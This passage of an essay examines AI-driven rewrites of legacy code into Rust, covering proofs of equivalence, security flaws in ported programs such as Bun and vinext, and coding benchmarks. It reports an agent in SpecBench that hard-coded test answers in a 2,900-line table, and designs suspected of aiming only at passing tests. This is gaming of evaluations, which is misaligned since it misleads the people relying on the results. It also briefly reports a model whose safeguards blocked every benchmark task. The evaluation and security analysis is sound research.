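Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library. Their example is a library that lets a program open some data, read it in pieces and close it. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this never fails. Suppose there are 64 bytes of data and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The library should limit the second request to the remaining 24 bytes, but it compares the request with the total of 64 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is valid but misses this bug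 because the harness reads only once, while programs ordinarily read the data in several pieces.

Published harnesses for 29 libraries turn their input into any permitted series of calls. Proving such a harness is harder, because the proof has to cover arbitrarily long series of calls and all the state the library keeps between them. I think any proof that a rewritten library is equivalent to the old one needs to cover these too.

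### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof depends on a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and a mistake in that description can make a valid proof misleading. IRONPROOF, for example, ignores COBOL's truncation.

Proofs about a restatement of a program apply to the real program only if the restatement is accurate. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model restate part of Anthropic's software in Lean. The exercise was useful and led to 16 sets of fixes, but proofs about the Lean version still depend on how well it matches the original code. Tolmach and Klaus think that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty will shift to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions.

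Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by compiling the real code, but they still have to describe the library functions it calls. Their system includes descriptions of 49 Rust functions and assumes that each is correct. They also set the permitted inputs for each program by hand. If they specify that a number is never negative, but an old part of the company's software passes −1, the proof does not apply to that call.

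Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that a proof about the compiled program holds even if the compiler has bugs, so the owner does not have to trust the compiler. However, the proof applies only to that compiled program. Anthropic's proofs cover RISC-V versions, while most servers and office computers use x86 processors. Leip's team has produced what it believes is the first such proof for a complete x86 Linux program.

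*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol, working from its machine code. The proofs fill about 6.5 million lines, which only the proof checker needs to process. They rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove. People still have to read those lines, because only a person can judge whether they express what Signal's users need.

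Errors can also be in the software a program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib written and verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime, so it is worth continuing to fuzz a program after it has been verified.

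Most proofs leave out speed as well. Anthropic's theorem requires a program to finish, but it would still hold if the program took a week. The theorem covers only single-threaded programs, so it can't rule out the lost updates that occur when two threads change the same counter. All these proofs also assume that the processor works as its manual describes.

### The old program as the specification

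Specifications are hard to write, and owners of legacy code rarely have one. A proof of equivalence doesn't need one, because the old program already defines the right answer for every input. The new program can still compute that answer differently. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents replaced functions with faster ones and proved that the results stayed the same. Some rewrites removed intermediate data or changed the order of the calculation. Whole applications sped up less than single functions did, and four test cases did not get faster. For a migration, this suggests first making a plain, faithful translation, and then proving each improved version equivalent to it.

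The disadvantage of proving equivalence is that the old program's bugs become part of the specification. The Java function wrongly returns a negative number as the absolute value of −2,147,483,648. The Rust version would have to return the same number to be proved equivalent, even though it would then be impossible to prove that either version never returns a negative result.

Dasu and colleagues found a worse case in BMC, a program that handles network traffic. In some situations it returned the code 2, which its programmer evidently meant as "let this packet through". The code has that meaning in one part of the Linux kernel, but in the part where BMC ran, it means "drop the packet". A strictly equivalent translation would keep dropping these packets and would still be proved correct.

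An owner can instead prove that the two versions agree except on a written list of inputs. For the absolute-value function, the list has one entry. The owner then decides what the new program should do for each input on the list, and a test or a second proof can confirm that it does so. If the list is too long to read, the translation probably isn't ready.

For most large systems, it would make sense to start with short functions where a small error is expensive. In a payroll program, these might be the tax and rounding rules. At Kim and colleagues' average of $2.91 each, proving 50 such functions would cost about $145 in agent fees, though difficult ones would cost more. Most of the work would be describing the old language's arithmetic correctly, including the way COBOL cuts off digits.

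## Checking the security of the new program

A rewritten program can pass every test, match the old one on millions of requests, and still let a stranger read a customer's records. Tests and comparisons mostly use inputs that ordinary users might send, but an attacker looks for one that nobody else would think of. Even a proof that the two programs are equivalent doesn't show that the new one is secure, because an equivalent program reproduces any security hole in the old one.

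### What Rust prevents

Most rewrites into Rust aim to get rid of memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that could use a block of memory after freeing it, or free it twice. It also rejects data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. The compiler usually can't determine which position in a list a program will access, so it adds a check before each access that stops the program if the position doesn't exist.

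That check would have prevented Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a C library that encrypts web traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message with an overstated length, and the server would return that many bytes, including whatever was next to the message in its memory. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time. Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, put the cost of the cleanup at $500 million or more.

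Crashing is much better than leaking passwords, but it can still be a security problem. Bun's Rust version originally crashed on UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes. Anyone who could send such text to a server that decoded it could probably have crashed the server.

The best evidence that Rust helps in practice comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Bradley and Sastry note that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The yearly number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 five years later, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

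Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android has about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a small number to base a rate on, but the conclusion survives the uncertainty. If flaws turn up at random and the expected number is $\lambda$, the chance of finding no more than one is:

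$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

This probability falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about 4.74. Over five million lines, that is 0.95 flaws per million lines, still about a thousandth of the figure for C and C++. More seriously, the comparison counts only flaws that somebody has found, and people have had much longer to search the C code.

The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, where unsafe code could write past the end of a block of memory. Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would also have prevented attackers from exploiting the flaw. Scudo surrounds large blocks with guard pages, which are areas of memory that crash a program if it tries to access them. Vander Stoep therefore argues for keeping such defences after a move to Rust. Google, however, removed the sandboxes for the GIF library after the rewrite.

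These figures mostly describe new code that Google's engineers wrote in Rust from the start, so they could choose a design that suits the language. A translator that keeps the structure of a C or Zig program still passes raw addresses around and has to use unsafe code to work with them. The Android figures therefore show what well-written Rust can achieve, but a machine translation has to be checked before anyone assumes it is as good.

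### Bun's 13,000 unsafe blocks

Vander Stoep estimates that about 4% of Android's Rust is inside unsafe blocks, and Sumner gives the same share for Bun, or about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. If unsafe Rust were as likely as C to contain a memory flaw, Android's 200,000 unsafe lines should contain about 200 flaws, but Google had found one. At C's rate, Bun's unsafe lines would contain about 27.

Vander Stoep suggests three reasons why unsafe code in Android has done so much better than that. Most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, programmers wrap the block in a function that ordinary code can't misuse, and reviewers check the block especially closely. The wrapper functions failed in Bun.

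On 15 May 2026, the day after Sumner merged the Rust code, somebody filed an issue complaining that it "fails even the most basic miri checks". Miri is a tool that runs a Rust program very slowly and examines each memory access. According to Rust's own documentation, it can detect reads outside a block, use of freed or uninitialised memory, and data races. The issue concerned a function for storing file paths. The blog wiggels-dev.pages.dev (2026) gives a simplified version, and the mistake comes down to this:

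```rust
fn keep(text: &[u8]) -> &'static [u8] {
    unsafe { std::mem::transmute(text) }
}
```

The function receives a reference to some text that may soon disappear. The word `'static` promises that the text will last as long as the program runs, and `transmute` forces the compiler to accept this. Another programmer could then write:

```rust
let name = Box::new(*b"index.js");
let kept = keep(&*name);
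drop(name);
println!("{:?}", kept);
```

The third line frees the text and the fourth reads it. These four lines contain no unsafe code, so Rust's compiler ought to reject them, but `keep` has given it false information. Rust programmers call such a function unsound. It defeats the purpose of the unsafe marker, because someone looking for the bug would start with the marked blocks and might find nothing wrong in the part of the program that crashed.

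In Zig, a pointer doesn't specify how long its memory stays valid, so the original function was acceptable as long as its callers were careful. The agents copied it. Bun's developers fixed the Rust version by marking the whole function unsafe and documenting what its callers have to guarantee. A proper fix would have meant changing about 70 places that call it. Programmers can now see that the function is unsafe, but the compiler still can't check that they meet its requirements. Another blog, nlsmdn.vercel.app, reports that a second person filed an issue on the same day about a different kind of undefined behaviour, also copied from a pattern that is legal in Zig.

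Bun's developers responded quickly by setting up Miri for selected packages written entirely in Rust, according to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), a changelog from 17 May. The changelog also lists a fix to a function that reads UTF-16 files. The function had loaded a file as a list of single bytes and then relabelled it as a list of two-byte units. Rust requires a program to free memory with the same alignment it used to allocate it, and freeing the relabelled list broke that rule. The new code copies the bytes into a separate list allocated for two-byte units.

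Four days later, Bun's AI-written *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that programmers could replace about 9,300 with safe code and that about 4,000 would have to stay, mostly where Bun calls C and C++ libraries. The first of its eight steps was to fix the unsound functions, even though this wouldn't lower the count. That is the right order because one function like `keep` can cause errors anywhere in the program, while a block that makes one correct call to a C library does no harm.

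For the same reason, raw counts are a poor way to compare projects. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* reports that about 19% of the 127,000 published Rust packages it surveyed use the word `unsafe`, mostly to call code in other languages. nlsmdn.vercel.app calculates that Bun has about twice as many unsafe blocks per line as Deno, another program for running JavaScript. But Bun's audit notes that Deno keeps the code that connects it to its JavaScript engine in a separate package, so part of the difference comes from how each project divides its code into packages.

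By July, Bun had been through 11 rounds of review by Anthropic's security tool, and Sumner's team was running Miri automatically on a growing part of the code. The team also fuzzed every parser, the parts that read formats such as CSS and YAML. The fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes after 100 billion runs. None of these checks is complete. Miri examines only the code that a test runs, and it can't follow most calls into C libraries. The security tool also comes from the same company as the model that wrote the code.

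Rust also protects only the parts of a program written in Rust. About a fifth of Bun is C++, and it includes several C libraries. In October 2026, a flaw was found in a decoder for Brotli, a common compression format. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) reports that the flaw affected Bun, Node.js and several Python packages, and that researchers had used it to run their own code on one version of Node.js. The rewrite didn't remove the flaw because it left the decoder unchanged. The October fixes that Allam mentioned include an updated decoder.

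### vinext's missing checks

Many security holes involve no memory error. *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), a changelog from two days after Bun's merge, lists fixes for 36 security issues that an attacker could reach. One of them, which was not a memory error, affected the encrypted connections that Bun keeps open and reuses. A program can choose to open a connection without checking that the server is the one it claims to be. Before the fix, a later request that required this check could reuse the unchecked connection and send its data to the wrong server. Some of the 36 issues may have come from the Zig version, and the changelog does not separate them from mistakes in the port.

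The clearest example of such flaws is vinext, a replacement for Next.js, which many developers use to build websites. Faulkner directed AI agents to write it for the internet company Cloudflare in February 2026, at a cost of about $1,100 (*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*). It passed more than 2,000 tests, some taken from Next.js, and covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers. Faulkner called it experimental and advised caution, though a few customers were already using it on live websites.

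Security companies began testing the new program almost at once. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes an overnight scan by the company's AI tool that produced 45 findings. A researcher threw out the false alarms and the least important findings, confirmed 24 by hand, and rated four as critical.

The worst flaw could show one user's data to another. A web server handles many requests at once, so it has to keep each visitor's details separate. vinext fell back on a shared storage area when the normal one was missing, which was always the case on Cloudflare's own servers. Suppose Alice's request arrives and vinext stores her login details. While it waits for a database, Bob's request arrives and his details replace hers. When the server returns to Alice's request, it reads Bob's details and sends her his page. Rust would not have prevented this, since the race is between requests rather than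 threads. The tests missed the flaw because they sent one request at a time.

Another flaw let people bypass the login check. Web addresses can represent a character by a percent sign and a code, so `%61` means the letter a, and `%25` means the percent sign itself. Hacktron's researcher requested `/%2561dmin`. vinext decoded this once, which gave `/%61dmin`, and passed it to the code that checks logins. That code protected only addresses beginning with `/admin`, so it let the request through. A later part of vinext decoded the address again, got `/admin`, and sent the administrator's page without a login. Each part worked correctly by itself. Next.js avoids the problem by decoding the address once and passing the result to every stage.

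vinext also skipped login checks altogether for addresses beginning with `/api`, where programs usually fetch data. In Next.js, the checks cover these addresses unless a developer excludes them. A company that moved its website to vinext without changing its own code could therefore have left its customer data open to anyone.

The fourth example is lost hardening, meaning that the new program lacks a protection the old one had. Both programs save answers to avoid fetching them again. Next.js doesn't share a saved answer if the request contained login details. vinext identified saved answers by address, method and content, but not by user, so the first user's profile went to everybody who requested a profile afterwards. According to Hacktron, the Next.js rule grew out of past incidents and appears in neither its documentation nor its tests. Agents working from those two sources had little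 chance of finding it.

A line-by-line translation of the old code is less likely to lose such rules, because each is somewhere in that code, even if nobody remembers why. This favours keeping the old structure when a program handles logins or payments. In the Oakridge experiment, agents were also much more likely to miss a deleted check when the code had been reorganised.

*How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) reports another way around vinext's logins, found after thousands of agents had searched for 24 hours. Vercel, which develops Next.js, found seven flaws, two of them critical, as its chief executive announced on X (rauchg). All three companies had something to gain from the bad news, since Vercel competes with Cloudflare, while Hacktron and the company behind Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) sell security testing. But Hacktron published commands that anyone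 could run, and Cloudflare fixed the problems.

Because Hacktron and Vercel searched separately, their results allow a rough estimate of how many flaws there were in total. Hacktron says that Vercel found "a few" of the same ones. Suppose it was three. Hacktron had then found three of the seven flaws that Vercel knew about, and if it found the same proportion of all flaws, the total would be:

$$\frac{24 \times 7}{3} = 56$$

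The estimate is crude, since some of the 24 were minor and the overlap is a guess. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because two searchers tend to find the same easy flaws. Anyone commissioning a security review can use the same method. If two independent reviewers find almost entirely different problems, there are probably many more to find.

### File races and timing leaks

People make such mistakes too. The Rust coreutils, also called uutils, are basic commands, such as those for copying and deleting files, that volunteers rewrote by hand from the C originals. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, adopted them in October 2025. In the original `date` command, the option `-r` prints the time a file was last changed. The Rust version accepted the option but printed the current time. Ubuntu used this command to decide when to look for updates, so some computers stopped checking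 automatically for updates, including security fixes.

A security audit of the tools came later. Commands like these need one because administrators often run them with full control of the computer, which makes race conditions on files dangerous. Suppose a command checks that `report.txt` is an ordinary file and then opens it to write. Between the two steps, another user could replace `report.txt` with a link to the file that stores everybody's passwords, and the command would overwrite the passwords. Rust prevents data races between the threads of one program, but it doesn't prevent other programs from changing files on the disk. The usual remedy is to open the file once, then check and write to that open file, so that replacing the file at that name has no effect. A translator can easily lose this precaution because Rust's most convenient file functions look up the file by name each time.

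In cryptography, a new program can give the right answer and still reveal a secret by how long it takes. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte password token with the correct one and stops at the first byte that differs. A guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to reject. By timing many attempts, an attacker can find the first byte, then the second, and so on. This needs at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ different guesses, whereas guessing the whole token could take $2^{128}$.

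Careful C programs compare secret tokens with a function that always examines every byte, so that the running time doesn't reveal how much of a guess was correct. In Rust, the obvious translation is `==`, which may stop early. Both versions accept and reject the same tokens, so testing the output wouldn't reveal the difference, and most proofs ignore running time. Someone has to find these comparisons in the old code and make sure that the new version uses an equivalent from a cryptography library. They also have to check that the new version still erases passwords from memory after use, because a translator that preserves only the program's results could remove that code.

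### Whether old code is safer

An owner might reasonably object that developers have had years to fix the old program's flaws. At Android's historical rate, a C library of 20,000 lines would have about 20 memory flaws over its lifetime. If researchers have already found 18 of them, a rewrite in Rust can prevent only two, and a hurried rewrite could easily introduce more than two flaws of another kind. Google's strategy reflects this. Vander Stoep credits most of Android's improvement to writing new code in Rust, while much of the old C and C++ remains.

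The objection was stronger when searching for flaws took a lot of expert time. Google's BigSleep and Claude's proofs have both found bugs that fuzzing missed, and attackers can use similar tools. The two flaws left in the old library therefore matter more now, because someone is much more likely to find them.

But AI can search the new program for flaws just as quickly, as vinext's developers discovered. It can also help to fix the old one. An owner who has AI find and repair the last two flaws in the C library gets much of the benefit of a rewrite without the risks. Nobody can be sure that no other flaws remain, though, and the main argument for Rust is that it removes most memory errors whether or not anyone has found them.

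Whether a program is worth rewriting for security therefore depends more on what it does than on its age. A rewrite makes most sense for code that reads complicated files from untrusted sources, such as images, fonts or compressed data, because memory errors are the main danger there and the code makes few decisions about access. Google has replaced several such parsers in its Chromium browser with Rust versions. The case for a rewrite is weakest for code that handles logins and permissions, where Rust prevents few of the likely mistakes and the old program's accumulated fixes are most valuable.

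### The Great Refactor

Bradley and Sastry want to do this on a national scale. They propose a non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would cost about $100 million over five years, with the US government paying most of it and industry the rest. The organisation would choose libraries that many programs depend on but few people maintain. It would also test the translations, help existing maintainers adopt them and pay for outside security reviews.

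They estimate that this would save $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $4.8 million per incident, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Each vulnerability therefore costs $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion means preventing about 74,000 memory flaws, or 740 per million lines. This is close to Android's historical rate for C and C++. But people have already fixed many such flaws in old libraries. If only a tenth remain, the saving falls to $200 million, which is still twice the cost but leaves much less room for error.

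The budget also shows where the difficulty lies. It sets aside $5 million for AI services, or five cents per line, and most of the rest for people. Fifteen of them would be Rust engineers who validate the translations. Over five years, with 250 working days a year, each would be responsible for:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{15 \times 5 \times 250} \approx 5{,}300 \text{ lines a day}$$

Nobody can review that much code properly, so the plan depends on automatic checks. Bradley and Sastry say that good candidates should already have enough tests to validate a translation, but a library that two volunteers maintain in their spare time is unlikely to have them. In DARPA's trial on one large library, libgit2, only one of six translators came close to producing a correct version.

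Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that attackers would turn to other kinds of flaw, that tests might miss mistranslations, that many organisations install updates late, and that maintainers may not know Rust. The last risk seems the most serious to me, because a library needs somebody to look after it for decades. If its maintainers reject the Rust version, the organisation has to maintain it alone, and its funding runs for five years. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which they use to show how dangerous neglected libraries can be, also fits the proposal badly. Log4j is written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors, and they admit in a footnote that the flaw was of another kind.

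A smaller version would be easier to justify. It could start with a few dozen widely used parsers that have plenty of real files for testing, then count the flaws found in the new versions.

### The missing before-and-after count

There seems to be no controlled study yet that counts the vulnerabilities in a set of programs before and after AI translated them, with equal effort spent searching both versions. The published evidence covers only parts of the question. Farrukh and colleagues looked at whether overflow bugs survived translation, and Dasu and colleagues found bugs in the original programs, but neither study gives totals for both versions.

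A proper study could start with versions of C libraries from just before serious flaws were found in them. Researchers would translate these versions into Rust without mentioning the flaws, then try each known attack on the translations. Some attacks would still work, some would only crash the program, and some would do nothing. This would measure which flaws a rewrite removes. To measure which flaws it adds, security reviewers would spend equal time looking for unknown flaws in the C and Rust versions. They should also review a third version, in which AI had repaired the C code without translating it. Otherwise the study would credit Rust with improvements that came from having AI look at the code.

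Recent models have probably read about famous flaws in their training data, so the researchers would need some obscure or unpublished ones too.

### What to ask for before switching over

In the meantime, an owner has to judge each rewrite separately. The old program's list of past security fixes is a good place to start. Each fix should become a test that tries the original attack on the new version. If the rewrite was a redesign, somebody should also search the old code for protections that aren't on that list, such as Next.js's rule about saved answers. They should then find where the new program provides each one.

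Permissions are easy to compare by machine. Suppose a website has 200 addresses and three kinds of visitor: administrators, customers and people who have not logged in. A script can request every address as each kind of visitor, in five spellings, including doubly encoded ones. That makes 3,000 requests, which take a few minutes. The old and new versions should admit and refuse the same requests. Another script should log in as two customers, send hundreds of requests from both at the same time, and check that neither receives the other's data. These two tests would probably have caught the four flaws in vinext described above.

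For a Rust program, the owner should ask for a written reason beside every unsafe block and a list of the functions that hide unsafe code from their callers. Those functions need the closest reading. The developers should run Miri on all the code that doesn't call other languages, and fuzz the rest with a tool that detects memory errors. They should also list every C or C++ library that remains in the program, with its version, so that the owner can tell whether the next flaw like the one in Brotli affects the program. The owner should keep sandboxes and hardened allocators for at least the first year.

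An outside reviewer should then attack the finished program, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote it. Hacktron's tool produced many findings, but the company found that someone who knew how the program would be used still had to decide which ones mattered. The owner should budget for that person's time as well as for the scan.

Somebody has to be responsible for security reports after the switch. Hacktron's researcher sent his findings to Cloudflare by three routes and says he received no acknowledgement, although the fixes appeared. Somebody also has to follow security reports about the old program and carry each new fix over to the new one, as with pgrust.

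## Telling a reproduced solution from a new one

Nearly every method described so far depends on having the old program. Anyone who treats a successful rewrite as a sign of wider ability first needs to know how much of the success came from that program.

### What a rewrite provides

A model rewriting legacy code has three kinds of help. The old code specifies what the new program must do and shows one way to do it. An agent can use the tests and the old program to check within minutes whether its latest change worked. The model's training data also contains many similar programs, possibly including the one it is translating.

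An evaluator can withhold each of these. If the evaluator hides the source code but lets the agent run the old program, the agent loses the worked solution but can still observe the required behaviour. If the agent gets only a written description, it loses the program as well. The evaluator can also keep the tests secret until the agent has finished, so the agent can't check its work against them. Training data is the hardest to remove because the model has already learned from it, so evaluators look for tasks that resemble little of it, such as problems in a rarely used language or problems written after the model's training ended.

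It is best to withhold one thing at a time. If hiding the source code and the tests together lowers a model's score from 90% to 20%, nobody can tell which of the two it needed.

The choice of tests greatly affects whether an agent appears to have solved a task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from reading a data format to writing an operating system kernel, and showed them only some of the tests. Every leading model did very well on the visible tests but consistently failed hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the test cases.

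### Grades of novelty

"New" can mean several things in engineering. File compression has examples of each:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a known program | Typing out an existing compression library from memory |
| Adapting a known design | Writing a compressor in Rust that uses the same method for a new file format |
| Combining known techniques in a new way | Joining Lempel and Ziv's method to Huffman's, as programmers did in the 1980s |
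| Devising a technique nobody had | Huffman's way of calculating the best short codes for common symbols (1952), or Lempel and Ziv's replacement of repeated text with a reference to an earlier copy (1977) |

Zip files still use the combination in the third row. Most paid software work is adaptation, and so are rewrites, even ones as large as pgrust's first versions.

These grades describe the result, not how someone reached it. A student who worked out Huffman's method without having heard of it would add nothing to the field but would show real ability. Researchers can rarely establish that a language model had not read about a method, so the most convincing evidence that it worked out a solution itself is a result better than any published before.

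### The C compiler that 16 agents wrote

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. This is the best-known test of how far agents can get without being given any source code. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

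The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and the video game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, was the first Claude model to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real project.

It also had serious faults. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC, the free compiler that normally builds Linux, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. An x86 computer starts Linux with 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. He tried hard to fix several of these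 faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking parts that had worked.

Carlini calls this a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Traditionally, clean-room programmers must never have seen the original code, and nobody can guarantee this of a model trained on public code.

The agents could also use GCC to check the new compiler. While they were working through test suites, each agent could take a different failing test. But the Linux kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini wrote a script that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which were the majority, with GCC. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it crashed, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. A search that halves the number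 of candidates each time can find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten attempts. Each agent could then work on a different file. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, so the script also had to search for pairs.

The agents never received GCC's source code, but they could check their work against GCC almost as closely as if they had been rewriting it.

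### Lattner's review

Chris Lattner created the LLVM compiler system and Clang, the C compiler built on it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) went through the project's full history and found a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The overall design appeared in the first major commit and followed standard practice. Even the names of internal operations, such as `GetElementPtr` and `Mem2Reg`, came from LLVM. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

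He was generally impressed, as Willison (2026) noted, and called the compiler a milestone because its many parts fitted together. But he saw "nothing novel" in it. He also thought some of the design choices looked like ways of passing tests, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. Its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this.

Lattner concludes more generally that AI coding works well when a machine can check success, but that inventing a new abstraction is different because "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist".

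His description of the compiler is hard to dispute, since he knows the field and anyone can inspect the code, but the compiler is weaker evidence for the wider conclusion. Carlini asked for a compiler that was compatible with GCC and could build Linux, and he specified part of the internal design. An original design would have brought the agents no benefit and made failure more likely. A person given the same instructions would probably have followed the textbook too. The faults Carlini could not get Opus 4.6 to fix are evidence about one model in February 2026, and several newer models have been released since.

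### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

MirrorCode, developed by the research group Epoch AI with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests something similar in a more controlled way. An agent gets a program it can run but not read, its documentation and some example tests. Without internet access, it has to write a new program that gives exactly the same output. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden until the end, so an agent cannot succeed by storing the answers. The agent never sees how the original is organised, so it has to devise its own structure. Epoch AI contrasts this with translating code piece by piece.

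One of the 25 programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all of the 2,001 tests except one about date annotations, so strictly speaking no model had solved it.

When Epoch AI released the full benchmark in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simple programs such as a calendar. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows more computing per attempt, so its scores can't be compared with these.

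*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is harder because the agent sees none of the tests. It covers 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. In May 2026 the researchers tried nine models, and none passed every test for any program. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

A score of zero sounds worse than it is. The typical program had 770 tests. If an agent's version passed each one independently with a probability of 99%, its chance of passing them all would be:

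$$0.99^{770} \approx 0.0004$$

At 99.9% per test, the chance rises to 46%, so a small improvement in accuracy could take a model from solving almost nothing to nearly half.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argued that no agent could solve the benchmark, since it has to satisfy tests it never sees. Yang and colleagues reply that the agent can run the original program and see what it does. They also checked all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented option. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at two effort settings, writing it in C at one and in Python at the other. Some of the other 199 programs may still have tests that an agent could not anticipate with any reasonable amount of exploring.

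The early scores also partly reflect how soon the models stopped. In 98% of the runs, the agent submitted its work before reaching any limit. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands and cost 33 cents per program, whereas Epoch AI let one MirrorCode run continue for 19 days at a cost of $2,600.

A ProgramBench score listed for Claude Fable 5, a newer model, might really belong to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5 on that benchmark, meaning its safeguards kept it from doing any of the tasks itself.

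### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Both benchmarks let a model use programming languages it knows well. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, took this away by setting problems in five languages that people invented mainly as jokes or puzzles. Public code in them is between 1,000 and 100,000 times rarer than code in Python. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. This program adds the number in one memory cell to the number in the next:

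```
[->+<]
```

The brackets repeat whatever is inside them until the current cell reaches zero. Each time, the program subtracts 1, moves one cell to the right, adds 1 and moves back.

*EsoLang-Bench* reports that leading models that solved 85% to 95% of standard programming problems solved between 0% and 11% of problems in esoteric programming languages. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no measurable difference, but letting the model see the results of running its program helped. Sharma and Chopra took the failure of the examples as a sign that prompts mostly bring out what a model already learned in training and teach it little.

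Scores soon rose. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later study of six coding agents on four such languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%. Some of the rise occurred because these agents could run an interpreter any number of times and submit three answers per problem.

The strongest agents did not usually write the rare language themselves. In a second article, Vaughan (2026) explains that they wrote Python programs that produced it. For example, this line of Python prints a Brainfuck program that prints the letter A, whose character code is 65:

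```python
print("+" * 65 + ".")
```

When the researchers banned this method, scores fell by as much as 63 percentage points. The agents using it still had to work out the unfamiliar language's rules well enough to generate correct code, so they weren't simply avoiding learning the language. A sensible human programmer would use the same method. This is encouraging for a company with its own in-house language if it can give the agent a working interpreter. Without one, the first study's results may be the better guide.

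The problems themselves were ordinary programming exercises that required no new techniques, so the benchmark tests whether a model can adapt familiar ones to an unfamiliar setting.

### Measuring memorisation

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers in training will score too high. Suppose it can reproduce a share $m$ of the answers from memory and can solve a share $a$ of unfamiliar problems. Its score will be:

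$$s = m + (1 - m)\,a$$

If a model has memorised half the answers in a benchmark and can solve 40% of problems that are new to it, it scores 70%. A bank with private COBOL code that no model has seen should expect a success rate nearer to 40%.

Researchers can test directly for memorisation by giving a model the opening lines of a source file and asking it to continue. If the model reproduces a long passage exactly, it has memorised that passage. If it doesn't, it may still have memorised the passage, because a different prompt might produce it. Epoch AI screened its MirrorCode programs for memorisation. Models succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not account for most of the results, but it cannot rule out some effect.

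Another check is to change the task so that a memorised answer no longer fits. Yang and colleagues made models write their programs in a different language from the original. Scores for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those for the three GPT models each rose by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. If the models had mostly been reproducing the original code, all the scores should have dropped. The models could still have translated the original code from memory, though, so this check is not decisive.

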